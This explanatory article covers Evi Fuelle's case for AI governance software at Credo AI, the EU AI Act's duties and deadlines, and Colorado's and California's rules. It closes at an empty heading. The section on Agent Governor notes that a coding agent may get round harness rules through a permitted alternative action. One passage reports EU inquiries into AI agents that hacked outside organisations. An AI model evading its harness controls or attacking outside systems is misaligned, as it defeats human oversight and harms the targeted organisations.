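# Evi Fuelle on how AI governance software fits into regulation

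## Who is Evi Fuelle, and what does AI regulation ask of firms?

Evi Fuelle is a technology policy specialist who led policy work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Fuelle later became global AI policy lead at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to developers of AI models. At Credo AI, Fuelle argued that firms need organised records of the AI they have, the harm it could do and the steps they have taken against that harm. An AI governance platform is software in which a firm records its AI systems, the rules that apply to them and the evidence that it meets those rules.

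Fuelle made this argument as the European Union was finishing the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, and then as firms were preparing for it. Much of the case for the software therefore depends on what the law requires, who must comply, and by when.

### Fuelle's career and Credo AI

Fuelle started in trade policy, at the Trans-Atlantic Business Council and then with the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee at the US Department of Commerce. From 2015 to 2019 she worked on cybersecurity and privacy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies. The Atlantic Council's *Evi Fuelle* page credits her with launching ITI's first working group on AI. Between 2019 and 2022 she advised on digital economy policy, including the draft AI Act, at the EU's Delegation in Washington, which is in effect its embassy. She later joined a company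 that helps firms comply with the Act.

Fuelle was global policy director at Credo AI. She also joined the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that writes policy guidance. The OECD's *Evi Fuelle* page lists her as a business stakeholder in the expert group. By August 2025, her Atlantic Council biography listed Scale AI as her employer.

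Credo AI was founded in 2020 and sells its platform to large companies. In a July 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute, *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), Fuelle said their sectors included financial services, insurance and healthcare. The platform includes a library of risk scenarios and controls (specific measures that a firm adopts to reduce a risk or meet a requirement). Fuelle called the library the most extensive on the market but gave no count or comparison. The interview was part of a series profiling the institute's own members, and its questions were friendly.

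By Fuelle's account, Credo AI's policy team took findings from AI researchers and the company's customers to policymakers, to show them "what works and what doesn't". It also told customers which risks worried policymakers and how they might find and reduce those risks, and worked with the company's product and research staff to put policies into practice. This gave Fuelle a view of regulation that few lawmakers or customers have, but it also meant that she was advising governments on workable rules while working for a firm whose sales grow when rules call for more governance.

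Credo AI used these contacts as a selling point. On its website, it described its platform as the only one "deeply integrated into the global policy and standards ecosystem" and pointed out that its founder, Navrina Singh, sat on the committee that advises the US president on AI. In October 2023, nine months before the EU published the final law, the company put a product on general sale for tracking readiness for the "expected EU AI Act".

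### Risk levels and roles in the AI Act

The Act attaches duties to AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish four levels:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High risk. These systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties.
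- Transparency risk. People must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, for example, or that a video is a deepfake.
- Minimal or no risk. The Act sets no requirements for these systems. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put them at 85% of the total.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate, such as a surgical robot. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas and includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates a loan applicant's credit. Annex III is the most relevant part of the law for the banks and insurers among Credo AI's customers.

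Since the risk level depends largely on the use, the same model can be unregulated in one department and high-risk in another. A firm cannot work out its duties until it knows where it uses AI. This is the best legal argument for an AI inventory, a maintained list of the AI systems and uses that a firm builds, buys or runs. The Act does not require every firm to keep one, but a large company would probably need something like it to classify its systems. A provider who concludes that a system on the Annex III list is exempt because it poses no significant risk must still document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it.

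A firm also has to establish its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. If a software company sells a tool for ranking job applicants to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. As the law firm Taylor Wessing points out, the chain takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on the tool or modifies it substantially.

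Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone in the EU uses their system's output. An American company with European job applicants may well be affected.

### What the Act requires

Providers of high-risk systems bear most of the burden. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by another law firm, CMS, covers eighteen duties, four of which matter most to the case for governance software.

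The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life to identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and address them. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must draw up technical documentation that shows authorities how the system complies with the Act, and must keep it for at least ten years. It must design the system so that people can understand and monitor it, and override or halt it when necessary. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor its performance, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the system if it does not comply.

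Before sale, a high-risk system must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. An outside body does this for some products. Among the uses listed in Annex III, however, only biometric systems can require an outside body, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of hiring or credit-scoring tools assess their own systems. If an authority later has doubts, it will start with the file the provider compiled.

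A firm can meet its documentation duties by writing documents, but making a model accurate or giving an operator a working stop button takes engineering work. Software that stores records helps directly with the documentation and only indirectly with the engineering.

Deployers have less to do than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions when using a high-risk system and tell people when it plays a part in decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

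The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other firms use to build their own systems. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Seers, a compliance software vendor, summarises the further duties for providers of such models as rigorous risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. A bank that builds a credit tool on a general-purpose model will need the provider's documentation to complete its own.

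### Fines and dates

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives maximum fines of EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and EUR 15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. For large companies the higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes EUR 500 million. A group with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could in principle pay EUR 700 million for a banned practice and EUR 300 million for breaching its high-risk duties. Providers of general-purpose models also face a maximum of EUR 15 million or 3%, and the European Commission imposes those fines itself, according to its *Article 101* page.

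Many guides to the Act now give the wrong dates. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The current schedule comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
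| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
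| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products covered by Annex I |

The amendment gave makers of hiring and credit tools sixteen more months to meet the Annex III duties, which had been due on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council said they had delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system built to an official European ("harmonised") standard meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards, on quality management for AI providers, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

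The amendment also eased other requirements. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Fines for "small mid-caps", companies just above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized firms, are now capped at the lower of the two figures, except for banned practices. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm relying on the exemption for existing systems will want a record of when each system first went on sale and what has changed since.

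Credo AI was selling readiness for these duties in 2023, but because of the delay, no firm has had to meet the high-risk ones as of December 2026. The argument about governance software therefore lacks an enforcement record showing that firms with a platform did better than firms without one.

### Two voluntary frameworks

Credo AI's customers also use its platform to follow voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is a guide to handling AI risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work.

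ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are both voluntary, though a customer may require one of them in a contract. An outside auditor can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework. Neither is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following them may help a firm prepare for the Act but creates no legal presumption that the firm complies.

### The central claim and its texts

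Fuelle claims that firms can comply with laws such as the AI Act, and put responsible AI into practice, by keeping an inventory of their AI, assessing its risks, documenting how they address those risks, and managing all of this in a governance platform. She adds that this work benefits firms commercially because it earns trust.

The claim rests on only a few texts, all from Fuelle or the company that employed her. The July 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute gives Fuelle's views alone, while the October 2023 announcement of the readiness product gives the views of Credo AI as a company. Fuelle's record also includes slides for Connecticut from September 2023, an article from January 2025, and the foreword to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, not all of which she wrote alone. The report comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose *Evi Fuelle*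 page lists it among her contributions.

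## How is governance software supposed to turn legal duties into practice?

On 20 September 2023, Fuelle and Ehrik Aldana, a colleague at Credo AI, presented a four-step cycle to a Connecticut state task force on AI. A firm registers its AI systems, applies controls that fit the risk and context, gathers and evaluates evidence, and generates reports. Credo AI's platform follows much the same steps, which the company's product pages and blog posts describe in more detail.

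The supermarket chain that buys a tool for ranking job applicants can illustrate the cycle. A similar use worried US Senator Richard Blumenthal, who spoke about AI models that screen résumés and eliminate certain candidates, as quoted by News 12 Connecticut. In this example, the chain recruits in the EU, the tool scores each application and lists the best first, and the vendor's brand stays on the tool. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so the chain still has time to prepare.

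### Registering the tool

The chain's HR department starts by entering what the tool does, who sells it, whom it affects and where the chain will use it. In July 2023 Credo AI was promoting a registry for such entries as an "easy-to-use system of record for AI projects".

The chain then has to classify the tool. In *The EU AI Act: Take Steps Now to Start Governing Your AI*, Fuelle and Lucía Gamboa (2024) advised firms to begin by asking whether they have an "AI system" as the Act defines it. The definition depends on whether the software infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. A model that learned to score applicants from past hiring decisions meets the definition, but a filter that uses a human-written rule to reject every applicant without a driving licence probably does not.

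Next, the firm works out its role and the risk class of each use. Besides providers and deployers, Fuelle and Gamboa list distributors, importers, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. They also list general-purpose AI as a risk class, although the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025) similarly begins by advising companies to map their AI, clarify their role and determine whether the Act applies. A firm with five AI tools could do all this in a spreadsheet, so the case for a platform is stronger for a firm with hundreds.

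Credo AI turns these questions into an intake questionnaire. Rovilos and Gamboa (2025) write in *Navigating the EU AI Act Regulatory Obligations One Step at a Time* that the answers show whether the Act prohibits a use, which role the firm has, and whether the use is high-risk. For the chain's tool, they should show that the use is permitted and high-risk, that the chain is the deployer, and that the vendor is the provider. If the tool inferred emotions from video interviews, it might be prohibited, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

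The chain's duties under the Act all depend on correct classification, which requires accurate answers to the questionnaire. An HR manager who says that the tool "organises applications" may get the wrong classification. The questionnaire also cannot classify a tool that nobody registers. Credo AI now sells detection of such "shadow AI" as well.

### Choosing the controls

The platform recommends "policy packs" based on the questionnaire's answers. Credo AI's *Policy Intelligence* page describes these as laws, regulations and guidelines translated into "checklists of actionable steps". Rovilos and Gamboa list five packs for the AI Act, covering high-risk providers, high-risk deployers, technical documentation, transparency and general-purpose models. The chain needs the pack for deployers. If the vendor used the same platform, it would need at least the packs for providers and technical documentation.

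The separate packs matter because the two firms have different duties. Credo AI (2024) modelled its redesigned platform's workflows on Articles 9 and 17 of the Act, which cover risk management and quality management. Both are duties of providers, so a deployer that followed the workflows closely could spend its time documenting the vendor's work instead of its own.

The platform then produces a governance plan that lists the requirements for one use in one place. A risk register lists what could go wrong with that use and which controls might help. The chain's legal and HR staff choose among these suggestions and assign someone to each control.

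Turning a requirement into a control takes judgement. The law, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence", but it doesn't specify what a recruiter with 300 ranked applications should do. The chain might decide that a trained recruiter will read a random sample of the lowest-ranked applications each week and can overrule the tool. A policy pack can prompt that decision, but a manager has to set the sample size and give the recruiter time to read the applications.

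Credo AI also has to keep its packs up to date. The *Policy Intelligence* page still mentions fines of up to 6% of global revenue, the figure in the draft AI Act, though the final law sets 7%. The packs themselves may be current, but this old marketing page shows how easily legal content goes out of date, and customers depend on Credo AI's staff to notice each change. Even a current EU pack may not be enough. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states may keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does.

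### Gathering and evaluating evidence

Someone has to supply evidence that each control is in place. The duties in the chain below follow the European Commission's summary of Article 26, and the evidence is illustrative.

| Who | Duty | Evidence it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Use the tool as instructed | Vendor's instructions, recruiters' written procedure |
| Chain | Competent human oversight | Training records, cases where recruiters overruled the ranking |
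| Chain | Manage input data | Checks that job criteria and application data are relevant |
| Chain | Keep logs for at least six months | Retention settings, sample logs |
| Chain | Inform workers, their representatives and applicants | Dated notices |
| Chain | Report risks and incidents | Reporting procedure, messages to the vendor and authorities |
| Vendor | Manage risks throughout the tool's life | List of known risks, tests, changes made |
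| Vendor | Technical documentation | Description of the model, its data and its accuracy |
| Vendor | Conformity assessment | The vendor's own assessment |

Some of this evidence can reach the platform automatically. Credo AI (2025) connected its product to Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications, so that developers can run tests for problems such as bias and governance staff receive the results. That suits the vendor, which built the model. The chain has only bought access to the model, so it will probably depend on the vendor's test results unless it examines the rankings itself.

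Such an examination could start by comparing how often the tool shortlists men and women. Suppose it shortlists 90 of 300 men and 54 of 300 women. The rates are 30% and 18%, so a woman's chance of making the shortlist is 0.6 times a man's. Software can calculate that ratio every week and send an alert when it drops below a limit the chain has chosen. But the Act doesn't set a number that separates a fair ranking from an unfair one.

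Someone still has to find out why the rates differ. The men may have had more of the relevant experience, or the model may have learned from years when the chain mostly hired men. Equal rates would not prove the tool fair either, because it could shortlist men and women equally often while picking the best men and a near-random selection of women.

The same test for ethnicity needs data that the chain may not hold and that EU data protection law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. That may make testing easier, though applicants would still have to be willing to disclose their ethnicity.

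### What the final report proves

The platform turns the collected evidence into governance artifacts, such as an impact assessment or a bias audit. Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit* page says the software also automatically records every decision in the governance process. A finished report would include the hiring tool's classification and the reasons for it, the vendor's documents, the recruiters' role, the test results, any unresolved risks, and the name of the manager who approved the tool.

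The chain's board could read this report before the tool goes into use, and an authority could ask for it later, since deployers must cooperate with regulators. The chain could also use some of the material in a data protection impact assessment, which deployers must carry out where applicable, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes. The vendor would use its own records for the technical documentation behind its conformity assessment.

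If the entries are honest and the dates reliable, a complete record shows that the chain knew it was using the tool, identified it as high-risk, trained particular people to oversee it and had certain test results when it approved the purchase. If a rejected applicant complained two years later, the chain could use the record to establish who had known what.

The record proves much less about the tool. The vendor may have tested the tool on office workers in another country, while the chain is hiring shelf-stackers and butchers. A log can show that a recruiter approved 200 rankings in an afternoon but not whether the recruiter read the applications. Even a complete file can't show whether the tool ranks the chain's own applicants fairly unless someone has run a suitable test on them.

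Completeness scores have the same limit. Credo AI's *EU AI Act Readiness Pack* announcement describes a 2023 product that gives firms a "readiness score" showing gaps in their preparations. Two chains could earn the same score with tools of very different quality.

### Seven principles for changing laws

The chain may also recruit in US states with their own AI laws, and any of these laws may change. *Charting the Course for AI Policy* (Fuelle, 2025) called the mixture of laws, standards and voluntary codes a "policy soup". A firm that builds a separate procedure for each rule has to rebuild that procedure whenever the rule changes. Fuelle therefore recommended starting from the "common ground" that Credo AI saw repeated in state, federal and global policy, and summarised it in seven principles.

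The article lists the principles without defining them or showing which laws contain which. It also does not separate the work that software can do from the work that people must do. For the hiring tool, the division looks roughly like this:

| Principle | What software can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Carry out most of it | Staff must report tools and describe them accurately |
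| AI system tests | Carry out some tests | People choose the tests and interpret the results |
| Human oversight | Only record it | Recruiters must read applications and overrule bad rankings |
| Independent evaluation | Only hold the evidence | An outsider must examine the tool |
| Impact assessment | Only record it, in a template | People must work out which applicants could be harmed, and how |
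| Public notice | Carry out most of it | Someone must check that the notice is true and clear |
| Ongoing risk management | Carry out the monitoring | Managers must decide when to repair or stop using the tool |

The common ground can go beyond a particular law, as it does with independent evaluation. The AI Act lets the vendor of a hiring tool assess its own product, so the chain would have to ask for an outside evaluation in the contract or pay for one. Fuelle does not say how independent the evaluator should be. In a recommendation to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the American AI agent insurer AIUC said institutions should use skilled, functionally independent staff, and bring in outsiders when they lack the skill, independence or access to evidence. Under that looser standard, the chain's internal auditors might qualify.

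The EU's July 2026 amendment somewhat supports Fuelle's reasoning. It postponed the duties for hiring tools and softened the AI literacy duty, which Credo AI had written into each relevant policy pack. A firm with a good inventory and trained reviewers had little to redo, but one that had organised its work around the August 2026 deadline had to plan again.

The shared principles help less with details. The chain would not learn from the seven principles that it must keep its logs for six months, or inform workers' representatives before it starts using the tool. Fuelle acknowledged part of this, writing that firms should not expect complete agreement between regulators and would have to make "judgment calls", because cultures differ in the risks they accept. The principles save a firm from starting again with each law, but it still has to check each law's requirements.

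Fuelle also wrote that AI governance has no "silver bullet" and can work as part of a system of components rather than as a standalone product. This claim is more modest than one might expect from a software company, although the article ends by inviting readers to try Credo AI's platform.

### Credo AI's extension to agents

Credo AI changed its product considerably in 2026, after Fuelle had moved to Scale AI. The changes concern AI agents, which are systems that act on their own by running commands, editing files or using other software. The company's registry already recorded each agent's capabilities, access permissions and level of autonomy. By April 2026 Credo AI was also advertising maps of how agents depend on one another, which could help a firm see what else would break if one failed.

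In July, Credo AI introduced Agent Governor, which applies rules while an agent is working. Aldana (2026) explains in *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* that the product runs in the agent's "harness", the software that controls which tools and data the agent can reach. Agent Governor checks the agent at the start and end of a session, when a user enters a prompt, and before and after each use of a tool. At each check, it allows the action, blocks it, refers it to a person, or gives the agent advice. It also records the rule in force, the action and the reason for the decision.

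In Aldana's example, an agent fixing a security bug may read the program's code but not the store of passwords and keys. The governance software blocks destructive commands, and a named person must approve any new software component above a set risk level. This goes further than the 2023 cycle, because the platform now enforces some controls instead of only recording them.

Credo AI's *Agent Governor* page calls the product a research preview that works only with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Customers cannot yet write their own policies, and policy audits are "coming soon". Aldana reports that Credo AI has used the product internally but does not say how many harmful actions it stopped or how many harmless ones it blocked.

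According to the same page, an agent cannot reason its way around a rule in the harness. That is plausible for a specific action the software recognises, but an agent may be able to reach the same result through a different, permitted action. Fairness in hiring would be even harder to enforce this way, because a biased ranking may show up only across hundreds of applicants, and no single action would break a rule.

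Somebody must also interpret the law before writing it into code. Credo AI's *Addressing AI Trust by Moving from the Frontier to the Ecosystem* (2026), by a later global policy director, describes working out what a regulator intended and then choosing a suitable control, which could be an approval procedure, a step in the governance software or a rule that operates while the AI is running. A customer that installs Credo AI's ready-made rules therefore accepts the company's interpretation of the law.

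In September 2026 Credo AI added AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and presented it as a path to independent audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the process starts with a gap assessment, followed by technical testing and then the audit. This offers some of the outside evaluation that a platform cannot provide, but AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Accredited auditors collect the evidence and write the reports. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed.

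## Why does Fuelle say firms gain from governance, and does the evidence show it?

Fuelle argued that governance helps firms win customers, enter markets and adopt AI faster, as well as comply with the law. A firm that cares only about the law has reason to do the minimum, and to leave it until a deadline is close. Fuelle made the commercial argument in the July 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute, the January 2025 article that listed the seven principles, and the foreword to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The foreword, written with Joe Jones, director of research and insights at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), opens with the claim that AI governance is "not just a compliance exercise".

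### The business case

Together, the three texts make five claims:

1. Customers and business partners prefer to buy from firms they trust.
2. Good AI governance earns that trust.
3. Firms that comply early and make voluntary commitments find it easier to enter markets, in the EU and elsewhere.
4. Standards show firms what good governance looks like, so they can invest with more certainty.
5. Firms with trust, market access and certainty can therefore adopt AI faster.

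In the Responsible AI Institute interview, Fuelle called trust a "competitive differentiator" and said that good governance makes a brand more trustworthy. The claims about market access and standards come from the January 2025 article, where Fuelle presented them as lessons from a Credo AI summit. Speakers at the summit included people from NIST and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. None of the three texts contains a sales figure, a customer survey or an example of a firm that won a contract because of its governance.

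Governance could plausibly help vendors win some sales. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool will need the vendor's documentation, so a vendor who can supply it in a week has an advantage over one who needs three months. But once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, every vendor of credit-scoring tools in the EU will have to produce that documentation. Any advantage will then depend on what a vendor does beyond the legal requirements and whether the bank can recognize it.

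Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin, firms will have to comply with them to sell those systems there. Fuelle pointed to the AI Pact, a European Commission scheme that encourages firms to prepare before the deadlines. But a firm that was ready by the original date of August 2026 has no more legal access to the market than its slower competitors, so it can recover the cost of being early only from customers who care about early compliance.

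Fuelle gave ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a "harmonized" standard, which it is not under the AI Act's definition. Fuelle was right that firms need standards, but the ones that would have given them legal certainty in the EU did not exist in January 2025.

The conclusion of the IAPP report suggests how governance could speed up adoption even though reviews take time: a firm that sorts its AI uses by risk can quickly clear the many low-risk ones. Suppose a company has 200 proposed uses and a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours. If a half-hour questionnaire for each use shows that only 30 need a full review, the total falls to 400 hours, 100 for the questionnaires and 300 for the reviews.

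A company that used to review everything would save 80% of its reviewers' time, while one that used to review nothing would spend 400 extra hours. The second company would adopt AI faster only if its managers had been holding projects back for fear of the risks. Fuelle's argument is strongest for firms where caution or slow approvals are already the main limit on AI adoption.

### What the IAPP survey measured

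In spring 2024 the IAPP's annual governance survey included 25 questions on AI governance. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories responded. About 65% worked for organisations headquartered in North America and 24% for organisations based in Europe. Seven companies also provided case studies: Mastercard, TELUS, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Kroll, IBM, Randstad and Cohere.

Fuelle and Richard Sentinella, a research fellow at the IAPP, signed the executive summary, which begins with the statement that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations". The main results were:

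| Survey result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation is working on AI governance | 77% |
| AI governance is a top-five strategic priority | 47% |
| Somewhat or totally confident of complying with the AI Act | 52% |
| Not at all confident of complying | 14% |
| AI Act not in scope | 23% |
| Poor understanding of AI hinders governance | 49% |
| Missing or ineffective compliance technology hinders governance | 28% |
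| No tangible metrics for reporting on AI governance | 61% |

Among people who didn't say the Act was out of scope, about two thirds were confident. This shows that many organisations thought governance was worth working on and that their staff were fairly optimistic. The published results don't measure whether governance had made the organisations money, saved them time or prevented harm, so they aren't evidence that it did.

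The 61% figure particularly weakens the claim of proven value, because the lack of tangible metrics was the most common difficulty in reporting on AI governance. An organisation without such metrics may still benefit from governance, but it will struggle to show its own board that it does.

The results on AI governance committees come closest to showing an effect. The IAPP team writes that organisations with effective committees "see benefits" in the form of fewer difficulties. Of the respondents who complained of an unclear mandate for AI governance, 41% had a committee, compared with 49% of everyone working on AI governance. Of those who lacked metrics, 50% had a committee. Committees were therefore associated with clearer mandates but not with better measurement. Even the association with mandates could arise because companies with a clear mandate may be more likely to set up a committee.

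The survey has other weaknesses as evidence for the business case. Respondents judged their own organisations, and people who answer a professional association's governance survey probably value governance more than the average manager does. They also answered before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so they were predicting how they would cope with it. Credo AI, a vendor, helped produce the report.

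Organisations that used AI were more likely to be working on AI governance, but the IAPP team acknowledges that the data do not show which came first. Organisation size may explain part of the link. Large companies used AI more, and organisations with annual revenue below $100 million made up 39% of those not working on AI governance but only 15% of those that were.

Some of the report's advice rests on very small groups. The IAPP team considers audit departments poor candidates to lead AI governance, because 38% of respondents at organisations where audit leads it were "not confident at all" of complying with the Act. The other percentages for these organisations all fit a group of eight people, so the 38% is probably three respondents. Those three may also have been less confident because auditors are trained to notice missing evidence.

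The survey gives only modest support for buying software. Eight difficulties ranked above missing or ineffective technology, with poor understanding of compliance obligations and poor understanding of AI tied for first. A platform can guide staff through a questionnaire, but if they do not understand the questions, the firm may gain more from training them or hiring someone who does.

BCG's case study supports Fuelle's argument for keeping an inventory and organised risk records better than it supports the argument for buying a ready-made platform. BCG wanted a single tool to manage AI risk from the first idea to delivery, compared the commercial products and found that none met its needs off the shelf. It built its own, which lists all internal and client projects and records their risks and the measures taken against them. However, few firms have enough projects to justify building a tool,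 and the commercial products have changed since then.

IBM took a cheaper approach and extended the system it already used for privacy compliance. According to its case study, this helped it maintain the pace of AI development. All seven companies, including IBM, were describing their own programmes, and none gave before-and-after figures for cost, approval times or incidents.

A better test would follow similar firms with and without a governance platform and compare how long approvals take, how many staff hours they use and how often their AI systems cause harm. Neither Fuelle's texts nor the IAPP report cites such a comparison.

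### Fuelle's forecasts

Preparing early benefits a firm only if it prepares for the right rules. In April 2023, *How Businesses can Prepare for the EU AI Act* (Fuelle, 2023) urged companies to start at once and forecast what the law would require.

The article's predictions were most accurate on general-purpose AI. The Commission's original proposal had largely exempted it, but Fuelle expected new duties to test models and document them, perhaps in the style of model cards, short reports on how a model performs and where it fails. The final Act does require documentation, though the heavier duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk. Fuelle also warned that any account of the final text was speculation at that stage.

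Fuelle's timetable was too optimistic in expecting the Act to be final by December 2023 and enforceable "as soon as 2025". Negotiators reached a political deal that December, but the EU didn't publish the law until July 2024. Some duties began in 2025, but those for high-risk AI systems are still a year away.

Fuelle gave the maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of turnover, the figures in the draft law. The final law set a higher maximum for banned practices, but for breaches of the high-risk duties the maximum is half what Fuelle gave.

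Fuelle's forecast about liability did not come true. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt the rules on civil claims for damage to AI. Fuelle wrote that a company that breached the AI Act would also run a greater risk of having to pay damages under the directive, which would have made good records valuable in court. But the Parliament's internal market committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Injured people can still sue under other laws, but firms no longer have this particular reason to keep records.

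In the 2025 foreword, Jones and Fuelle predicted that the first penalties under AI-specific laws would "begin to set a global precedent" and force businesses to take governance seriously. The EU has since started to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euronews reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies.

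These cases concern the developers of the most powerful models and may end in fines, but a bank would learn little from them about how carefully it must document a credit tool. Enforcement against high-risk systems will depend largely on national authorities, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

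### Colorado's law changed before it began

In January 2025, Fuelle wrote that the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act had both "become enforceable". Colorado's governor had signed the state's act in May 2024, but its duties were not due to begin until February 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state then moved the date to 30 June 2026, while the law faced a federal legal challenge and industry criticism. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the original act as "never implemented".

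The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documentation, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review.

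Colorado dropped the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, so a firm that built an impact assessment process only for Colorado prepared for a duty that never applied. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* still advises firms to consider an AI inventory, because it helps them give the required notices. Of Fuelle's seven principles, the inventory is therefore still useful in Colorado, and public notice and human oversight are legally required in some form.

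California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day but differ in scope. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Suppose the supermarket chain with the hiring tool recruits in both states. If a trained recruiter reads each application, considers the ranking and has the authority to overrule it, the tool may fall outside California's rules but still fall under Colorado's. An inventory entry that records where the chain uses the tool and what the recruiter does with the ranking would help its lawyers determine which rules apply.

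### Credo AI's commercial interest

Credo AI stands to sell more when governments require more documentation, and it has asked them to require it. In November 2023, Credo AI's Navrina Singh told US senators that it was "essential to mandate" regular disclosures about responsible AI (Singh, 2023, *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*). Companies would report what percentage of their investment went to AI safety and governance, how they had evaluated their systems, and what they were doing to govern them. In the same statement, she promoted Credo AI's AI Trust Reports as "critical" for generative AI start-ups.

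Some of Singh's requests served Credo AI less directly. She asked for shared international standards, which would also help its competitors, and for test environments where firms could try out compliance methods without immediate penalties. Delaying penalties makes buying compliance software less urgent.

Fuelle's writing also has a commercial purpose. The April 2023 article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Credo AI's product. This is a reason to check the claims, but a company can profit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed. It may also know more than outsiders about where its customers struggle.

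Most of the errors in Fuelle's forecasts suited Credo AI. The AI Act came later than the 2023 article predicted, the liability directive never became law, and Colorado's act was not yet enforceable. These errors may be innocent, since lawmakers had announced the plans themselves and Fuelle was largely repeating them. The article also predicted a lower maximum fine for banned practices than the one adopted, which a vendor exaggerating the risk would not have done. Still, it would help a customer reading a vendor's forecast to ask what the software would be worth if the next deadline slipped.

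## Can compliance records take the place of safety?

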